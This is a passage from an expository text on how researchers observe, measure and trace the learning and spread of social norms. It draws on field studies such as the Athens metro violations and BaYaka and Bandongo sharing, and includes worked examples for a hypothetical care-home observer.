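Criticism appeared in 171 conversations (56%) and praise in only 22 (7%). Of the 171 cases, 22% were mockery, joking or mime, 41% were plain complaints, 35% were harsh criticism and 2% also involved violence. A newcomer there would learn little from praise alone. Wiessner thinks praise is rare because it threatens equality. Even thanking someone for sharing food implies that sharing is more than routine.

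Her notes also explain why some people stayed silent. Groups of three or more criticized someone in 128 cases, but everyone present took part in only 43 of them. Some of the silent people disagreed with the criticism. Others thought it was fair but kept quiet out of loyalty to a relative, or so that the offender would have enough support to stay in the camp. An observer who counted every silent person as a dissenter would therefore underestimate support for the rule.

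She could also overestimate it by treating every rebuke as evidence of a norm. The Ju/'hoansi said that about 6% of the criticisms were pure jealousy over possessions, and other people eventually told the complainers to be quiet. If a resident scolds a carer for sitting in "his" chair, the observer should watch how the other people in the room treat the resident.

Wiessner's figures are descriptive. She had collected the notes for other purposes, and a single offence could produce several of the conversations. She was not fluent, though she worked without an interpreter and asked when she was unsure. Because she took notes instead of recording the conversations, nobody else can code them to check her results.

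### Breaking a rule on purpose

An observer may wait weeks to see someone break a rule that people almost always follow, so some researchers break it themselves. In the 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent ten students into the New York subway to ask strangers for their seats, breaking the unwritten rule that a seat belongs to whoever takes it first. The press article *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat* (2015) describes how they worked in pairs, one asking and one observing, and tried four ways of making the request. Of 41 riders who were asked without being given a reason, 68% gave up the seat or moved over. According to Slate, riders were less likely to comply when the student offered a justification. This may be because people can reject a poor reason but have to guess at one when none is given.

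The students found it extremely hard to ask for a seat at all, and Milgram recalled feeling "as if I were going to perish" when he tried it. The norm deterred people mostly through their own reluctance, before anyone else could respond, so a tally of objections alone would suggest that the rule was weak. An investigator who stages a violation should therefore also record the violator's reluctance straight afterwards. This is weaker evidence than a count of objections, since a student may also be shy or dread refusal. John Sabini, who later wrote up the experiment with Milgram, had his own students repeat the exercise.

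*Norm enforcement in the city* (Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, 2012) mainly measured how bystanders responded to 300 staged violations in the busiest part of the Athens metro. People there were unlikely to meet again, so they had little to gain from correcting a stranger. In half of the violations, an experimenter stopped on the left side of an escalator, which people leave free for walking, and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds. The experimenter ignored a first request to move and complied with a second. In the other half, the experimenter dropped a piece of paper or an empty bottle three or four metres in front of a single passer-by. A colleague pretending to read a newspaper checked that the passer-by had seen it.

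Passengers punished the violator in 35 of the 300 cases (11.7%), including 29 of the 150 escalator cases (19.3%) but only 6 of the 150 littering cases (4%). Men enforced the rules more often than women, while the violator's height and sex made no detectable difference. On the escalator, an objection counted as enforcement only if the passenger insisted after the violator ignored the first request. Eight more people asked once and gave up, and including them would raise the escalator rate to about 25%.

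These rates are far lower than those in laboratory games, where 88.6% of participants in Athens paid at least once to reduce another player's earnings. The two figures measure different things, because a laboratory player has many chances to punish and a passenger has one. Still, the laboratory result would be a poor guide to how often a stranger in the metro speaks up.

### A coding sheet for the common room

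The same few details matter in all of these studies. An observer in the care home could record them on a sheet like this one, which I filled with invented entries.

| Column | What to write | First incident | Second incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Day, time, place, what was going on, who could see | Tuesday 4.10 pm, common room, cookery programme, six residents awake | Tuesday 3.00 pm, snack trolley, four people waiting |
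| Roles | Who acted and whom it affected, by role and not by name | New carer; residents watching television | Visitor; residents in the queue |
| Act | What the person did, in neutral words | Changed the channel without asking | Took a biscuit before the others |
| Response | The words or gesture, then a code: 0 none seen, 1 look or sigh, 2 joke or hint, 3 spoken objection, 4 practical step | Sighed and turned her chair away (1) | None seen (0) |
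| Who responded | Role, number, and who was present but stayed out of it | One resident; two carers said nothing | Nobody |
| Delay | Time from act to response, or the time watching stopped | About five seconds | None by 5.00 pm |

The observer should use the interviews to decide what counts as a violation before she starts observing. If she calls something a violation only when somebody objects, every violation will have drawn a sanction by definition. She should record unexpected objections on a separate list of possible new rules to ask about.

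The response columns need room for several people. When a student named Carraher asked an elderly woman for her subway seat, she refused sharply, the embarrassed man next to her offered his own seat, and another man lectured Carraher on his manners. The delay column has a precedent in *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, for which Przepiorka and Berger (2016) had a confederate play music on a phone in an open-plan train carriage and measured how long it took anyone to object, if anyone did. An entry of "none by 5.00 pm" is more accurate than "none", because someone may respond later, for example at supper.

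The sanction rate is the number of violations that drew a response divided by the number that somebody else could have noticed. Suppose the observer sees 60 channel changes. Staff ask first in 46 cases and do not ask in the other 14, but everybody else is asleep during two of those 14. Of the 12 remaining violations, three draw a spoken objection, four draw only a look or a sigh, and five draw no visible response. The rate is 3/12, or 25%, for spoken objections and 7/12, or 58%, for any visible response. The results should include both figures. With so few cases, both are very uncertain, and the true rate of spoken objections could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

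Looks and sighs are easy to miss or imagine, so two people should code some of the same incidents without conferring. For example, they could both watch 50 violations of various rules and record whether each drew a response.

| | Second coder: response | Second coder: none |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: response | 12 | 6 |
| First coder: none | 4 | 28 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. But since both usually write "none", they would often agree by accident. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

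κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance. The first coder records a response in 36% of cases and the second in 32%. By chance, both would say "response" in 0.36 × 0.32 of cases and "none" in 0.64 × 0.68, which adds up to 0.55. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is too low to rely on for a fine comparison. The coders' overall sanction rates, 36% and 32%, look reassuringly similar and would have hidden the problem. They should go through the ten disagreements, agree on what counts as a sigh, and try again with new incidents.

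### Why a strong norm may draw few sanctions

In the Athens study, passengers punished littering much less often than blocking the escalator, but they disliked it far more. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis asked 150 other passengers about one of the two violations. Of the 75 asked about littering, 68 said it bothered them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 34 of the 75 asked about the escalator. During four days in the station, the researchers saw no littering except their own. The norm against littering was therefore the stronger one by both measures, even though passengers hardly ever enforced it.

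Fear of retaliation explains part of this. Among people who disliked the violation but would not confront the violator, 72% gave this reason in the littering case and 45% in the escalator case. Most respondents thought that nearly everybody knew the littering rule, but only a third thought so of the escalator rule. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that a litterer therefore looks like someone who breaks rules deliberately and might turn nasty, whereas a person standing on the left might just be new to the metro. The person standing on the escalator was also in the way, and five of the 23 enforcers who explained themselves said they were only in a hurry. Discounting such cases lowers the escalator rate to about 14%, still more than three times the rate for littering.

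Even without any fear, rare violations produce few sanctions. If people break a rule on 1 in 100 occasions and sanction 80% of violations, an observer will see fewer than one sanction per 100 occasions. If they break another rule on 40 in 100 occasions and sanction only 10% of violations, the observer will see four. An observer who only counted sanctions would wrongly conclude that the second rule is more strongly enforced.

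Many sanctions are also subtle. A later version of the littering experiment counted subtle disapproval as well as direct objections. The Psychologist reports that nearly half of the violations in Switzerland drew some response, but only 10% drew a direct one. In New York, about a third drew some response and 4% drew a direct one. An observer who recorded only direct objections would have missed most of the enforcement in both places.

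Other sanctions happen later or away from the offence. One Ju/'hoansi leader listened in silence while people accused him of acting like a big shot and failing to share meat. Later he remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat widely. Men who resented a stingy neighbour often said nothing in public but told others privately that they would give him no meat after their next kill. People who produced little food were seldom criticised for it, but they had fewer marriage opportunities and exchange partners. Wiessner points out that a record of conversations cannot capture help that somebody quietly withholds. In the care home, the equivalent might be a colleague who stops offering to swap shifts.

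People also don't reliably respond more strongly to more serious offences. The science news service idw reports on an experiment in German railway stations in which researchers dropped a coffee cup, either alone or with a bag of rubbish. Travellers did not punish the larger violation more severely. All this makes the real common room harder to learn from than the simulated communities of Li and colleagues, where the newcomer can learn from public sanctions.

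### Observer effects and consent

Unlike the passengers in Athens, staff in a care home will know they are being studied, and they may become unusually polite when the observer comes in. Even an unrelated oddity can change behaviour. In an experiment on the Milan metro described by Nautilus, 38% of passengers offered a seat to a woman who appeared to be pregnant, and over 67% did when somebody dressed as Batman had also boarded. An observer in ordinary clothes is less distracting, but she should spend several days in the room before she starts counting and then check whether behaviour drifts over the following weeks. If the television keeps a log of channel changes, she can use it to check whether they become rarer when she is there. Field studies of robots have to allow for the attention that a robot would attract too.

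Staff should know what the observer is recording and be free to refuse, and the manager should not see notes about individuals. Ellickson used pseudonyms for everyone except public figures. Pseudonyms give little protection in a small home, where everybody knows who "the night nurse" is, so published examples may need altered details. Residents with dementia may be unable to give informed consent, in which case the observer needs an ethics committee's approval and whatever agreement the law requires from relatives or representatives. Even with these permissions, she should stop if a resident seems uncomfortable.

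Staged violations are harder to justify because the people who see them don't know they are staged. The case for staging them in a busy station is that telling people beforehand would spoil the result and that the harm is only a piece of litter or an eight-second delay. But a bystander has to decide whether to confront a stranger without knowing that he has been told to stay calm. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis themselves mention a pensioner who was severely beaten after asking two teenagers to stop smoking in the Munich subway. The experimenters are also at risk, since a passenger may lose his temper with them.

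The same reasoning does not apply to the care home, where an investigator should not stage violations against residents. They live there and cannot simply leave, and a resident confused by a sudden change of television channel may not understand an explanation afterwards. New staff and visitors will break rules by accident anyway, and recording those mistakes places no extra burden on the residents. If the investigator needs more cases, she could ask staff to agree to a few staged breaches in the staff room over the next month, without telling them when they will happen.

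### When observation and interviews disagree

In the Athens survey, 29.3% of people said they would enforce the escalator rule and 18.7% the littering rule, but only 19.3% and 4% of those who faced a violation did so. The escalator rule had the higher rate in both cases. Respondents could sincerely dislike litter and still not confront a stranger, because disapproving carries no risk and confrontation may carry a lot. Counting what people do is therefore better evidence of their behaviour, but an observer has to rely mainly on interviews to learn what they think or expect of one another, since a carer's frown does not show whether the carer privately supports the rule.

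Some conflicts disappear when the investigator asks the people involved about a particular incident. Suppose the carers say that they always ask before changing the channel, but the sheet contains the 14 cases in which they did not. She could ask what was happening on Tuesday at six, when somebody switched over and nobody minded. Asking why they don't do what they told her would put them on the defensive. A carer might explain that the news always goes on at six, so nobody needs to ask. The investigator should check this with a resident and against the sheet, because the carer could be inventing an excuse. If four of the five violations that drew no response were switches to the six o'clock news, and the residents confirm the exception, those four were not violations, and the rate of visible responses rises from 7 out of 12 to 7 out of 8.

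## Tracing how people learn norms

The carer who said that the news always goes on at six may have learned this by watching colleagues switch over without asking, by being told, or when a resident snapped at her one evening for leaving the cookery programme on. An investigator should ask the carer how she learned it, because this affects what she knows. A carer who was once told "always ask first" can repeat the rule but may not know that the news is an exception, while one who learned by watching may handle the news correctly but be unable to state any rule.

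Most research on how people learn norms is about children. Much of it concerns sharing, which is easy to measure and which most societies have rules about.

### Five ways to learn a norm

Lew-Levy and colleagues interviewed adults in the Republic of the Congo about how they had learned to share. They also review other researchers' observations of children. The table sorts some of those observations by route and adds an invented equivalent for the care home.

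| Route | Children learning to share | A new carer learning about the television |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and imitation | BaYaka children in Congo watch their mothers divide the evening meal | She sees colleagues ask before changing the channel |
| Instruction | Teachers in some Chinese schools lecture pupils on fairness | A colleague tells her to ask |
| Assigned tasks | Nayaka parents in India send children to other households with plates of food | A nurse sends her to ask the residents what they want to watch |
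| Play | BaYaka children dole out tiny portions of food to one another in a game | Staff act out awkward situations on a training day |
| Correction or teasing | Aka adults in the Central African Republic may insult a child who won't share, or withhold food | A colleague asks whether she has bought the television |

*Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* (Kärtner and Köster, 2024) describes how mothers ask small children for help. Mothers who see helping as the child's own choice ask, plead and explain, while those who see it as a duty make serious, insistent requests. A request can therefore teach children what the rule is and, through its tone, whether they may refuse.

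People also learn norms by seeing others corrected. Turner and colleagues describe an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Andrew Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult perform an action with an object, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell. If a second adult reacted angrily, the infants copied the action less often, but only when the angry adult could see what the infants were doing. Learning this way matters most for prohibitions, because there is no action to copy.

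### How little evidence children need

In a well-known experiment that Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello published in 2008, young children learned a game from an adult and then saw a puppet play it differently. Three-year-olds in such experiments object, and Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives "No, it does not go like this!" as a typical protest. This suggests that the children take the adult's way to be a rule for everyone, since they would have less reason to mind what the puppet did if they had learned only a useful technique.

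Marco Schmidt and colleagues found in 2016 that three-year-olds who had seen an adult use an object only once still protested when someone else used it differently. In their title, they call this readiness to infer a norm from a single action "promiscuous normativity". The inference can be wrong, since an adult may do something once for no reason. A new carer who saw the night nurse sit by the window once and concluded that the chair was the nurse's would make the same mistake.

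Children seem to want more evidence before they follow a norm that requires them to give something up. In experiments by Misch, Dunham, Chai and others, children aged four to eight gave more away after watching two or three people give generously, but not after watching one person do so several times. The three-year-olds in Turner and colleagues' study also seem to have counted people rather than demonstrations. Three adults each showed them a slow way to open a box once, and a fourth showed them a quick way three times. The children tried the slow way first on an average of 2.2 of the three boxes.

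Learners also infer what is right from what is common, without any evidence about approval. Heyes describes a study in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with remarks such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to find a questionable practice, such as paying cash to avoid tax, easier to justify if they thought it was common. This is only a correlation, and people may also exaggerate how common their own vices are. Inferring approval from behaviour could explain why most carers in the invented survey overestimated their colleagues' support for asking. They might have seen one another ask and assumed that they meant it.

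Following a rule is harder than knowing it when following it means getting less for oneself. In a study published in 2020, Bailey House and colleagues had children aged 4 to 15 in six societies play a simple dictator game, in which they chose between a generous and a selfish division. Some first saw a video of a local adult who called the generous choice right and the selfish one wrong, while others heard that both were fine. In all six societies, children who saw the first video chose generously more often. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and grew with age, and by ten the children's choices resembled those of local adults. The exact age is less certain, because a similar study of American children aged four to nine by McAuliffe, Raihani and Dunham found that a generous norm increased giving but that the effect did not clearly change with age. It also made no difference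 whether the experimenter described what other children gave or what the child ought to give.

### A tour of Neighborhood X

These experimenters stated the norm or demonstrated the behaviour they then measured. A newcomer usually has to extrapolate from whatever they happen to see. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) tested whether 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area could do this. The children first estimated how many of their neighbours would recycle, help an elderly person carry groceries, drop litter, keep a library book forever or keep somebody else's parcel. They then divided 13 quarters between themselves and an anonymous child from their neighbourhood.

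Next, the children saw a slideshow of a place called "Neighborhood X". It showed 11 situations, and the same actors behaved well in one version and badly in the other. For example, a woman either posted a letter that somebody had dropped or looked at it and walked on. The children then answered the same questions about Neighborhood X and divided another 13 quarters with a child who supposedly lived there.

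Children who saw the bad version of the slideshow thought that about half the residents of Neighborhood X would behave badly and only a minority would behave well. They expected the same with recycling, groceries and parcels, which the slideshow had not shown. They also gave away a median of five quarters in Neighborhood X, compared with six in their own neighbourhood. The good version made no clear difference to giving, perhaps because 72 of the 99 children had already given at least six quarters to a neighbour, leaving little room for improvement. Afterwards the children could help the experimenters with a dull encryption task, and how much they helped depended on how they saw their own neighbourhood and not on Neighborhood X.

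Schroeder and colleagues conclude that children quickly infer local norms and conform to them. The evidence for inference is strong, but the evidence for conformity is weaker because the child who received the quarters also lived in Neighborhood X. Children who gave less may have been following the local norm, or they may have thought that someone from such an unpleasant place deserved less. The experimenters could separate these explanations by asking children to imagine living in Neighborhood X and sharing with a visitor from elsewhere. The slideshow was also unusually consistent, since all 11 situations suggested the same norm, whereas a real street would have some litter and some people picking it up.

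### How BaYaka and Bandongo learned to share

Lew-Levy and colleagues' January 2026 study is valuable because its participants have to learn two sets of norms. They live in two villages on the Motaba river, where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers depend on each other's work and goods. BaYaka people are expected to share what they have with anyone who asks. Bandongo families treat goods as private property, share according to kinship and seniority, and keep track of debts. Sharing between the two groups traditionally follows ties between particular families.

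The researchers interviewed 66 adults, held 13 focus groups with adults and 12 with older children and adolescents, and ran a sharing game with 179 people. They asked each interviewee how they had learned to share within their own group and with the other group.

| First route named | Bandongo, own group | Bandongo, other group | BaYaka, own group | BaYaka, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 63% | 43% | 13% | 10% |
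| Observation or imitation | 23% | 34% | 77% | 71% |
| Play | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Worked it out alone | 14% | 23% | 6% | 3% |
| No answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Bandongo rules have more conditions, so children may need somebody to explain them. BaYaka live closer together and have less privacy, so their children see more sharing. Both explanations are plausible, but comparing two groups is not enough to tell them apart.

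The percentages are also a poor guide to how much people learned by each route. The researchers coded only the first route each person mentioned, although several often worked together. One Bandongo man recalled seeing how his father treated the BaYaka and also being told by him to share with them. Nobody mentioned learning through assigned tasks, yet the researchers had watched children carry plates of food to other households every evening. A chore like that is probably too ordinary for people to remember as a lesson.

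The study had no separate category for correction. A Bandongo woman recalled that when her father found she had cooked a meal and eaten it all herself, he told her she should give some to others. The researchers give this as an example of instruction, but it was just as much a reprimand. Earlier research among the neighbouring Aka found that adults passed on social norms through teasing and negative feedback, and saved instruction for practical skills. The 63% therefore reflects what adults first recall about childhood. In the care home, it would be better to ask somebody who started last month than somebody who started 20 years ago, and better still to watch a new worker's first few shifts.

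The adults also made free lists of the people they had learned from. For sharing within their own group, mothers had the highest salience, at 0.63 for Bandongo and 0.77 for BaYaka. Lew-Levy and colleagues write that nearly everyone put both parents near the top, but only 15 of the 31 BaYaka named their fathers. For sharing with the other group, mothers' salience fell to about 0.3 in both communities, and the BaYaka's most salient teachers were the Bandongo themselves, at 0.35. One BaYaka woman said that a Bandongo friend had given her pots, spoons and plates, so she gave things in return. Outsiders can evidently learn much about a group's norms by dealing with its members.

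### Do children learn both sets of norms at the same age?

Lew-Levy and colleagues had predicted that children would learn to share within their own group first. To test this, they gave each participant two candies and a choice between keeping both and giving one away. Everyone chose twice, once with an anonymous recipient from their own group and once with one from the other group. The researchers assumed that the probability of sharing at age x follows a curve

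P(x) = p_infant + (p_adult − p_infant) / (1 + e^(−b(x − a)))

where a is the age at which half of the change has happened and b is how quickly it happens. About 95% of the change is complete at age a + 3/b, which they call the completion age. They estimated one infant rate for everybody, 0.42, by extending the curves back from the youngest participants, who were five. The brackets below give 89% intervals.

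| Recipient | Adult sharing rate | Completion age |
|---|---|---|
| Bandongo, own group | 0.45 | 13.3 (6.2 to 20.2) |
| Bandongo, other group | 0.36 | 12.2 (6.1 to 18.4) |
| BaYaka, own group | 0.40 | 11.5 (5.1 to 18.3) |
| BaYaka, other group | 0.40 | 12.5 (6.0 to 19.2) |

They conclude that children acquire both kinds of norm on a similar timeline, mainly by middle childhood. The data hardly support this, because the estimated sharing rates for infants and adults are almost the same, which leaves very little change whose timing could be estimated. If the two rates were exactly equal, the second term of the formula would be zero, and every value of a and b would fit the choices equally well. The estimated completion age would then depend entirely on the prior, meaning what the researchers assumed about a and b before analysing the data.

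Those assumptions already made late childhood or adolescence likely. The prior for a was centred on ten years. In the protocol they published before collecting the data, Lew-Levy and colleagues drew 100 curves at random from the prior, and 98 were more than 80% complete by age 20. Since the estimated rates are not exactly equal, the choices contribute something, but probably not much. Repeating the analysis with the prior for a centred on 5 and then on 15 would test this. If the completion ages moved by several years each time, they would mostly reflect the prior.

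The comparison between the two norms is just as uncertain. For the Bandongo, the gap in completion age could be anywhere from about 11 years in one direction to 8 in the other. The probability that children learned the own-group norm first was 0.43 for the Bandongo and 0.57 for the BaYaka. Under the protocol, values close to 0.5 mean the data are inconclusive. They do not show that the timelines match. A larger sample would not easily fix this, because reliably distinguishing a sharing rate of 42% from one of 45% would take roughly 4,000 children and 4,000 adults.

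The interviews weakly support the original prediction. More children said they knew how to share within their group than across groups, and the gap was larger among older children. BaYaka adults mostly remembered learning to share with one another in early childhood, but were divided on whether they learned to share with Bandongo in early or middle childhood. Bandongo adults remembered learning both kinds of sharing in early childhood. The game may also be a poor measure of everyday sharing. BaYaka adults kept both candies about 60% of the time, even though they feel obliged to share almost anything, and Lew-Levy and colleagues warn that such games are unlikely to reflect how people share with neighbours they know.

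### Adults who join a group

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How we learn social norms*, propose that someone who enters an unfamiliar place learns its norms in three stages. In the first, "pre-learning", she looks for signs that a norm exists, such as notices, what most people do, and how they react to someone who acts differently. From these signs and her experience of similar places, she makes a first guess at the norm. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, she acts on the guess and adjusts it according to how people respond. In the third, internalization, the norm becomes a personal value, a majority rule she goes along with, or a default she no longer thinks about.

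The second stage can be written as a simple rule. If V is how acceptable she thinks an action is, from 0 to 1, then after each response

new V = V + α(response − V)

where α is how fast she learns, and the response is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Suppose that a new carer starts at 0.5, with α at 0.3, and changes the channel without asking. Three frowns in a row bring V down to 0.35, 0.25 and then 0.17.

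Silence is harder for her to interpret. In the observer's invented record, 5 of the 12 unasked channel changes that somebody could have noticed drew no visible response. If she took silence for approval, her estimate of approval would eventually settle near 5/12, or 0.42, and she would conclude that people here are fairly relaxed about such changes. But four of those five cases were switches to the six o'clock news. If she kept the news separate, her estimates would settle near 1/8 for other programmes and near 1 for the news, which is much closer to the truth. She can learn the norm from feedback only if she divides up the situations correctly, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that.

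The model organizes earlier findings, and nobody has tested all three stages together. But its third stage suggests how people come to follow rules unconditionally, like those in Gächter and colleagues' experiment who would wait at the red light whatever others did. They may have first followed similar rules only when others did, then stopped checking.

Good evidence on adults comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who often move between camps. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study that followed them as they moved and measured how much each person contributed to a common pool in an experimental game. The best predictor of a person's contribution was the average among others in their current camp. Their own earlier contribution, in many cases made in another camp, was a weaker predictor. Generous people seeking out generous camps does not easily explain this, because those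 people would have stayed generous as they moved.

Adults can also pick up a norm without meeting anyone. When Robert Cialdini and colleagues changed the amount of litter in a car park, that was enough to change how often people littered. In another study, more people littered when there was graffiti beside a sign forbidding it. The people in these studies were strangers passing through, and the Hadza often already know people in the camp they join. Somebody starting a job or joining an online forum, by contrast, deals with the same people for months, and they may forgive her early mistakes but later expect her to know better.

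### Inferring a rule from a few rebukes

Feedback shows that an action was wrong but not which rule it broke. Heyes describes work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues, who treat working out the rule as Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs in proportion to how well each one predicts the evidence. A learner compares possible rules by how likely the observed violations would be under each.

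Suppose there are eight things that a carer could do to the television, including changing the channel, switching it off, and adjusting the volume or the subtitles. The narrow rule is that one must ask before changing the channel or switching it off, which covers two of the eight. The wide rule is that one must ask before touching the television, which covers all eight. A new carer sees three rebukes, and each one is for changing the channel or switching the television off. If violations are spread evenly over whatever the rule forbids, each of these had a probability of 1/2 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by

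(1/2)³ / (1/8)³ = 4³ = 64 to 1.

She multiplies this by her starting odds. If she at first thought the wide rule ten times as likely as the narrow one, she should now favour the narrow one by 6.4 to 1. She has learned about the rule from the absence of rebukes for touching the volume, although nobody ever said that people were free to change it.

Nichols and colleagues use this approach to explain some puzzling features of moral rules. For example, people tend to read a rule as forbidding an act ("don't change the channel") rather than requiring them to prevent an outcome ("don't let the channel change"). The second rule is broader because it also forbids standing by while someone else changes the channel. A learner who only sees people rebuked for doing something, and never for letting it happen, has good reason to infer the narrower rule. The same reasoning supports the common assumption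 that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed.

This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that violations are evenly spread, however. Carers probably change the channel far more often than they adjust the subtitles. If changing the channel and switching off made up 90% of everything people did to the television, three such rebukes would be likely under either rule, and would favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)³, or about 1.4 to 1. A careful learner needs to know how often people do the other things without being rebuked.

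Variety has the opposite effect from repetition. The children who toured Neighborhood X saw people litter, jump a queue, pocket dropped money and ignore dog mess. A rule about litter would not cover all of that, so it was reasonable for them to infer something as broad as "people here don't care about others" and to extend it to parcels. Children and carers could reach such conclusions by calculating odds or by rougher methods, and a match between their judgements and the mathematics cannot show which they use. Programmers can have a machine calculate the odds explicitly, as a later section describes.

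### Did people evolve a special ability to learn norms?

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argued that humans inherit psychological mechanisms specifically for norms. One detects norms and works out their content. The other stores them and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. Everyone in this debate accepts that people learn the content of norms from others, but they disagree about whether the mechanisms for learning it evolved for that purpose. The argument for this "norm psychology" is that every society has norms, that norms matter greatly for survival and reproduction, that children grasp them early and without formal teaching, and that people follow and enforce them even when doing so doesn't benefit them.

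Heyes thinks that none of this requires an evolved mechanism specific to norms. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation may have arrived at similar solutions by ordinary learning. The importance of norms doesn't show that people have an instinct for them, since reading is also important and is too recent for such an instinct to have evolved. Early development would be good evidence only if children understood norms before they had met enough examples to learn from, and they meet a great many. Kalahari San parents, for example, are already encouraging babies to hand things over at eight months. A three-year-old who has seen an unfamiliar object used only once may protest when someone uses it differently, but she has spent years hearing adults say that things are done one way and not another.

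In Heyes's alternative account, general processes that humans share with other animals, such as learning from reward and punishment, shape much of people's behaviour without their noticing. Children also learn to think and talk explicitly about rules by conversing with people who already can. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", meaning a mental skill that people inherit culturally, as they do literacy.

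Heyes cites brain-imaging studies in which people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, as food or money does, and disagreement activated areas that respond to punishment. This is evidence against specialized machinery for norms, but it isn't decisive, because such machinery could use the same reward signals as everything else, and taste in music is hardly a typical norm. People's tendency to treat what is common as right is a better argument. Machinery that evolved to detect what people approve of should not be so easily influenced by what they merely do, unless copying the majority was usually safe for our ancestors. Heyes regards that reply as a fudge until somebody specifies when copying was safe.

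She also argues that people rarely give something up to punish strangers outside the laboratory, so there is less of an urge to punish that needs an evolutionary explanation. The low rates of punishment in the Athens metro fit this claim, but many passengers there said fear of retaliation would hold them back, so people can strongly want to punish and still rarely do it.

The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* finds that young children are often rather selfish and that generosity varies widely within and between cultures as children encounter local norms. These findings cast doubt on an inborn tendency to share. They are less of a problem for Sripada and Stich, who claim only that the means of learning norms is inborn.

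General learning seems to explain most of the evidence so far without assuming anything extra. But Heyes observed in 2023 that hardly anybody was testing the two views against each other. The two views make different predictions about children who hear little talk about rules. If Heyes is right, these children should be slower to reason about norms of any kind, including those of a group they have just joined. If Sripada and Stich are right, they should know fewer of their own group's rules but pick up new ones about as quickly as other children.

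## Tracing how norms spread and change

Suppose the observer returns to the care home after six months and finds that carers now ask before 30 of 60 channel changes, down from 46. They may have stopped asking because they saw colleagues stop, in which case the decline could well continue. But the home may also have hired people who never asked in their previous jobs, or bought a second television, so residents mind channel changes less. The two counts are consistent with all three explanations. To choose between them, the observer needs to know how a practice passes from person to person and how that differs from many people changing their behavior separately.

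### Who copies whom

Researchers who study cultural change distinguish learning from parents (vertical transmission), from peers (horizontal) and from other elders such as teachers or senior staff (oblique). The route affects how fast a norm can change. A rule that people learn only from their parents changes about as slowly as generations turn over, but peers can drop a rule within weeks. A senior nurse who trains every new carer in a care home can change a rule faster still, and her own habits may become the home's custom.

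Learners also favour some people over others. A new carer might do what most colleagues do, copy the one everybody respects, or copy the one who gets the best results, such as the calmest residents. Respect and success often go together, but people may also copy a respected colleague in matters unrelated to her skill. An investigator can tell these habits apart only where the majority, the respected colleague and the successful one behave differently.

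Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), worked out what copying the majority does to a whole group. Suppose that a share p of carers ask first, and that each new carer watches three colleagues picked at random. If all three do the same thing, she does it too. If they split two to one and she copied one of them at random, she would side with the majority two-thirds of the time. A preference for the majority raises this to (2 + D)/3, where D runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (she always sides with the majority). Averaging over all the trios she might see gives the share of new carers who ask:

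p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With p = 0.6 and D = 0.3, the added term is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144, so p′ is about 0.614. The change is small, but if each intake replaces the last, the share passes 90% after 13 rounds. If the share starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.386 and keeps falling. Two similar homes could therefore end up with opposite customs because one started just above half and the other just below.

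Copying the majority cannot explain how a rare practice catches on, since it always works against whatever is rare. Copying successful people can, because others may imitate a carer whose residents are visibly happier, however unusual her methods are. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* adds two habits that the equation leaves out: sticking with one's last choice, and joining whatever is becoming more popular. A carer with the second habit might stop asking when she notices that asking is in decline, even while most of her colleagues still ask. The paper reports online games in which 148 people in small groups chose repeatedly between two options after seeing how popular each had been in the previous round. Models without these two habits represented individuals' choices unrealistically.

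### How advice turns into a prohibition

The equation also leaves out changes that people make to a practice as they copy it. For example, they often shorten a rule when they pass it on in words. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, studied the effects of this shortening with a version of the game of telephone. American adults read about an island where purple berries were unsafe for creatures called Glerks to eat because the berries were poisonous to them. They then wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Each person in the next "generation" read only one of these messages, picked at random, before writing their own, and this continued for four generations. Other versions replaced the berries with dangerous rivers, trees, bushes or caves.

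Over the generations, more people wrote a bare instruction ("Don't eat the purple berries") and fewer gave the reason. Later generations were also more inclined to see a rule, although the first generation, who read the original text, had been told nothing about rules or punishment. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that eating the berries (or the equivalent) was forbidden rose from 3.48 in the first generation to 4.32 in the fourth. Agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

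Partington and colleagues explain this by two mild biases. Teachers prefer short messages, and a learner who receives only the instruction cannot pass on the reason for it. Learners also tend to read a bare instruction as a rule. A variant in which Glerks only found the berries "icky" supports the second claim. People who received a bare instruction agreed 1.25 points more strongly that eating the berries was forbidden than people who also received a reason. The messages were assigned at random, so they probably caused the difference. Later generations in this variant also came to believe that the berries were dangerous, with the average rating rising from 2.68 to 4.62.

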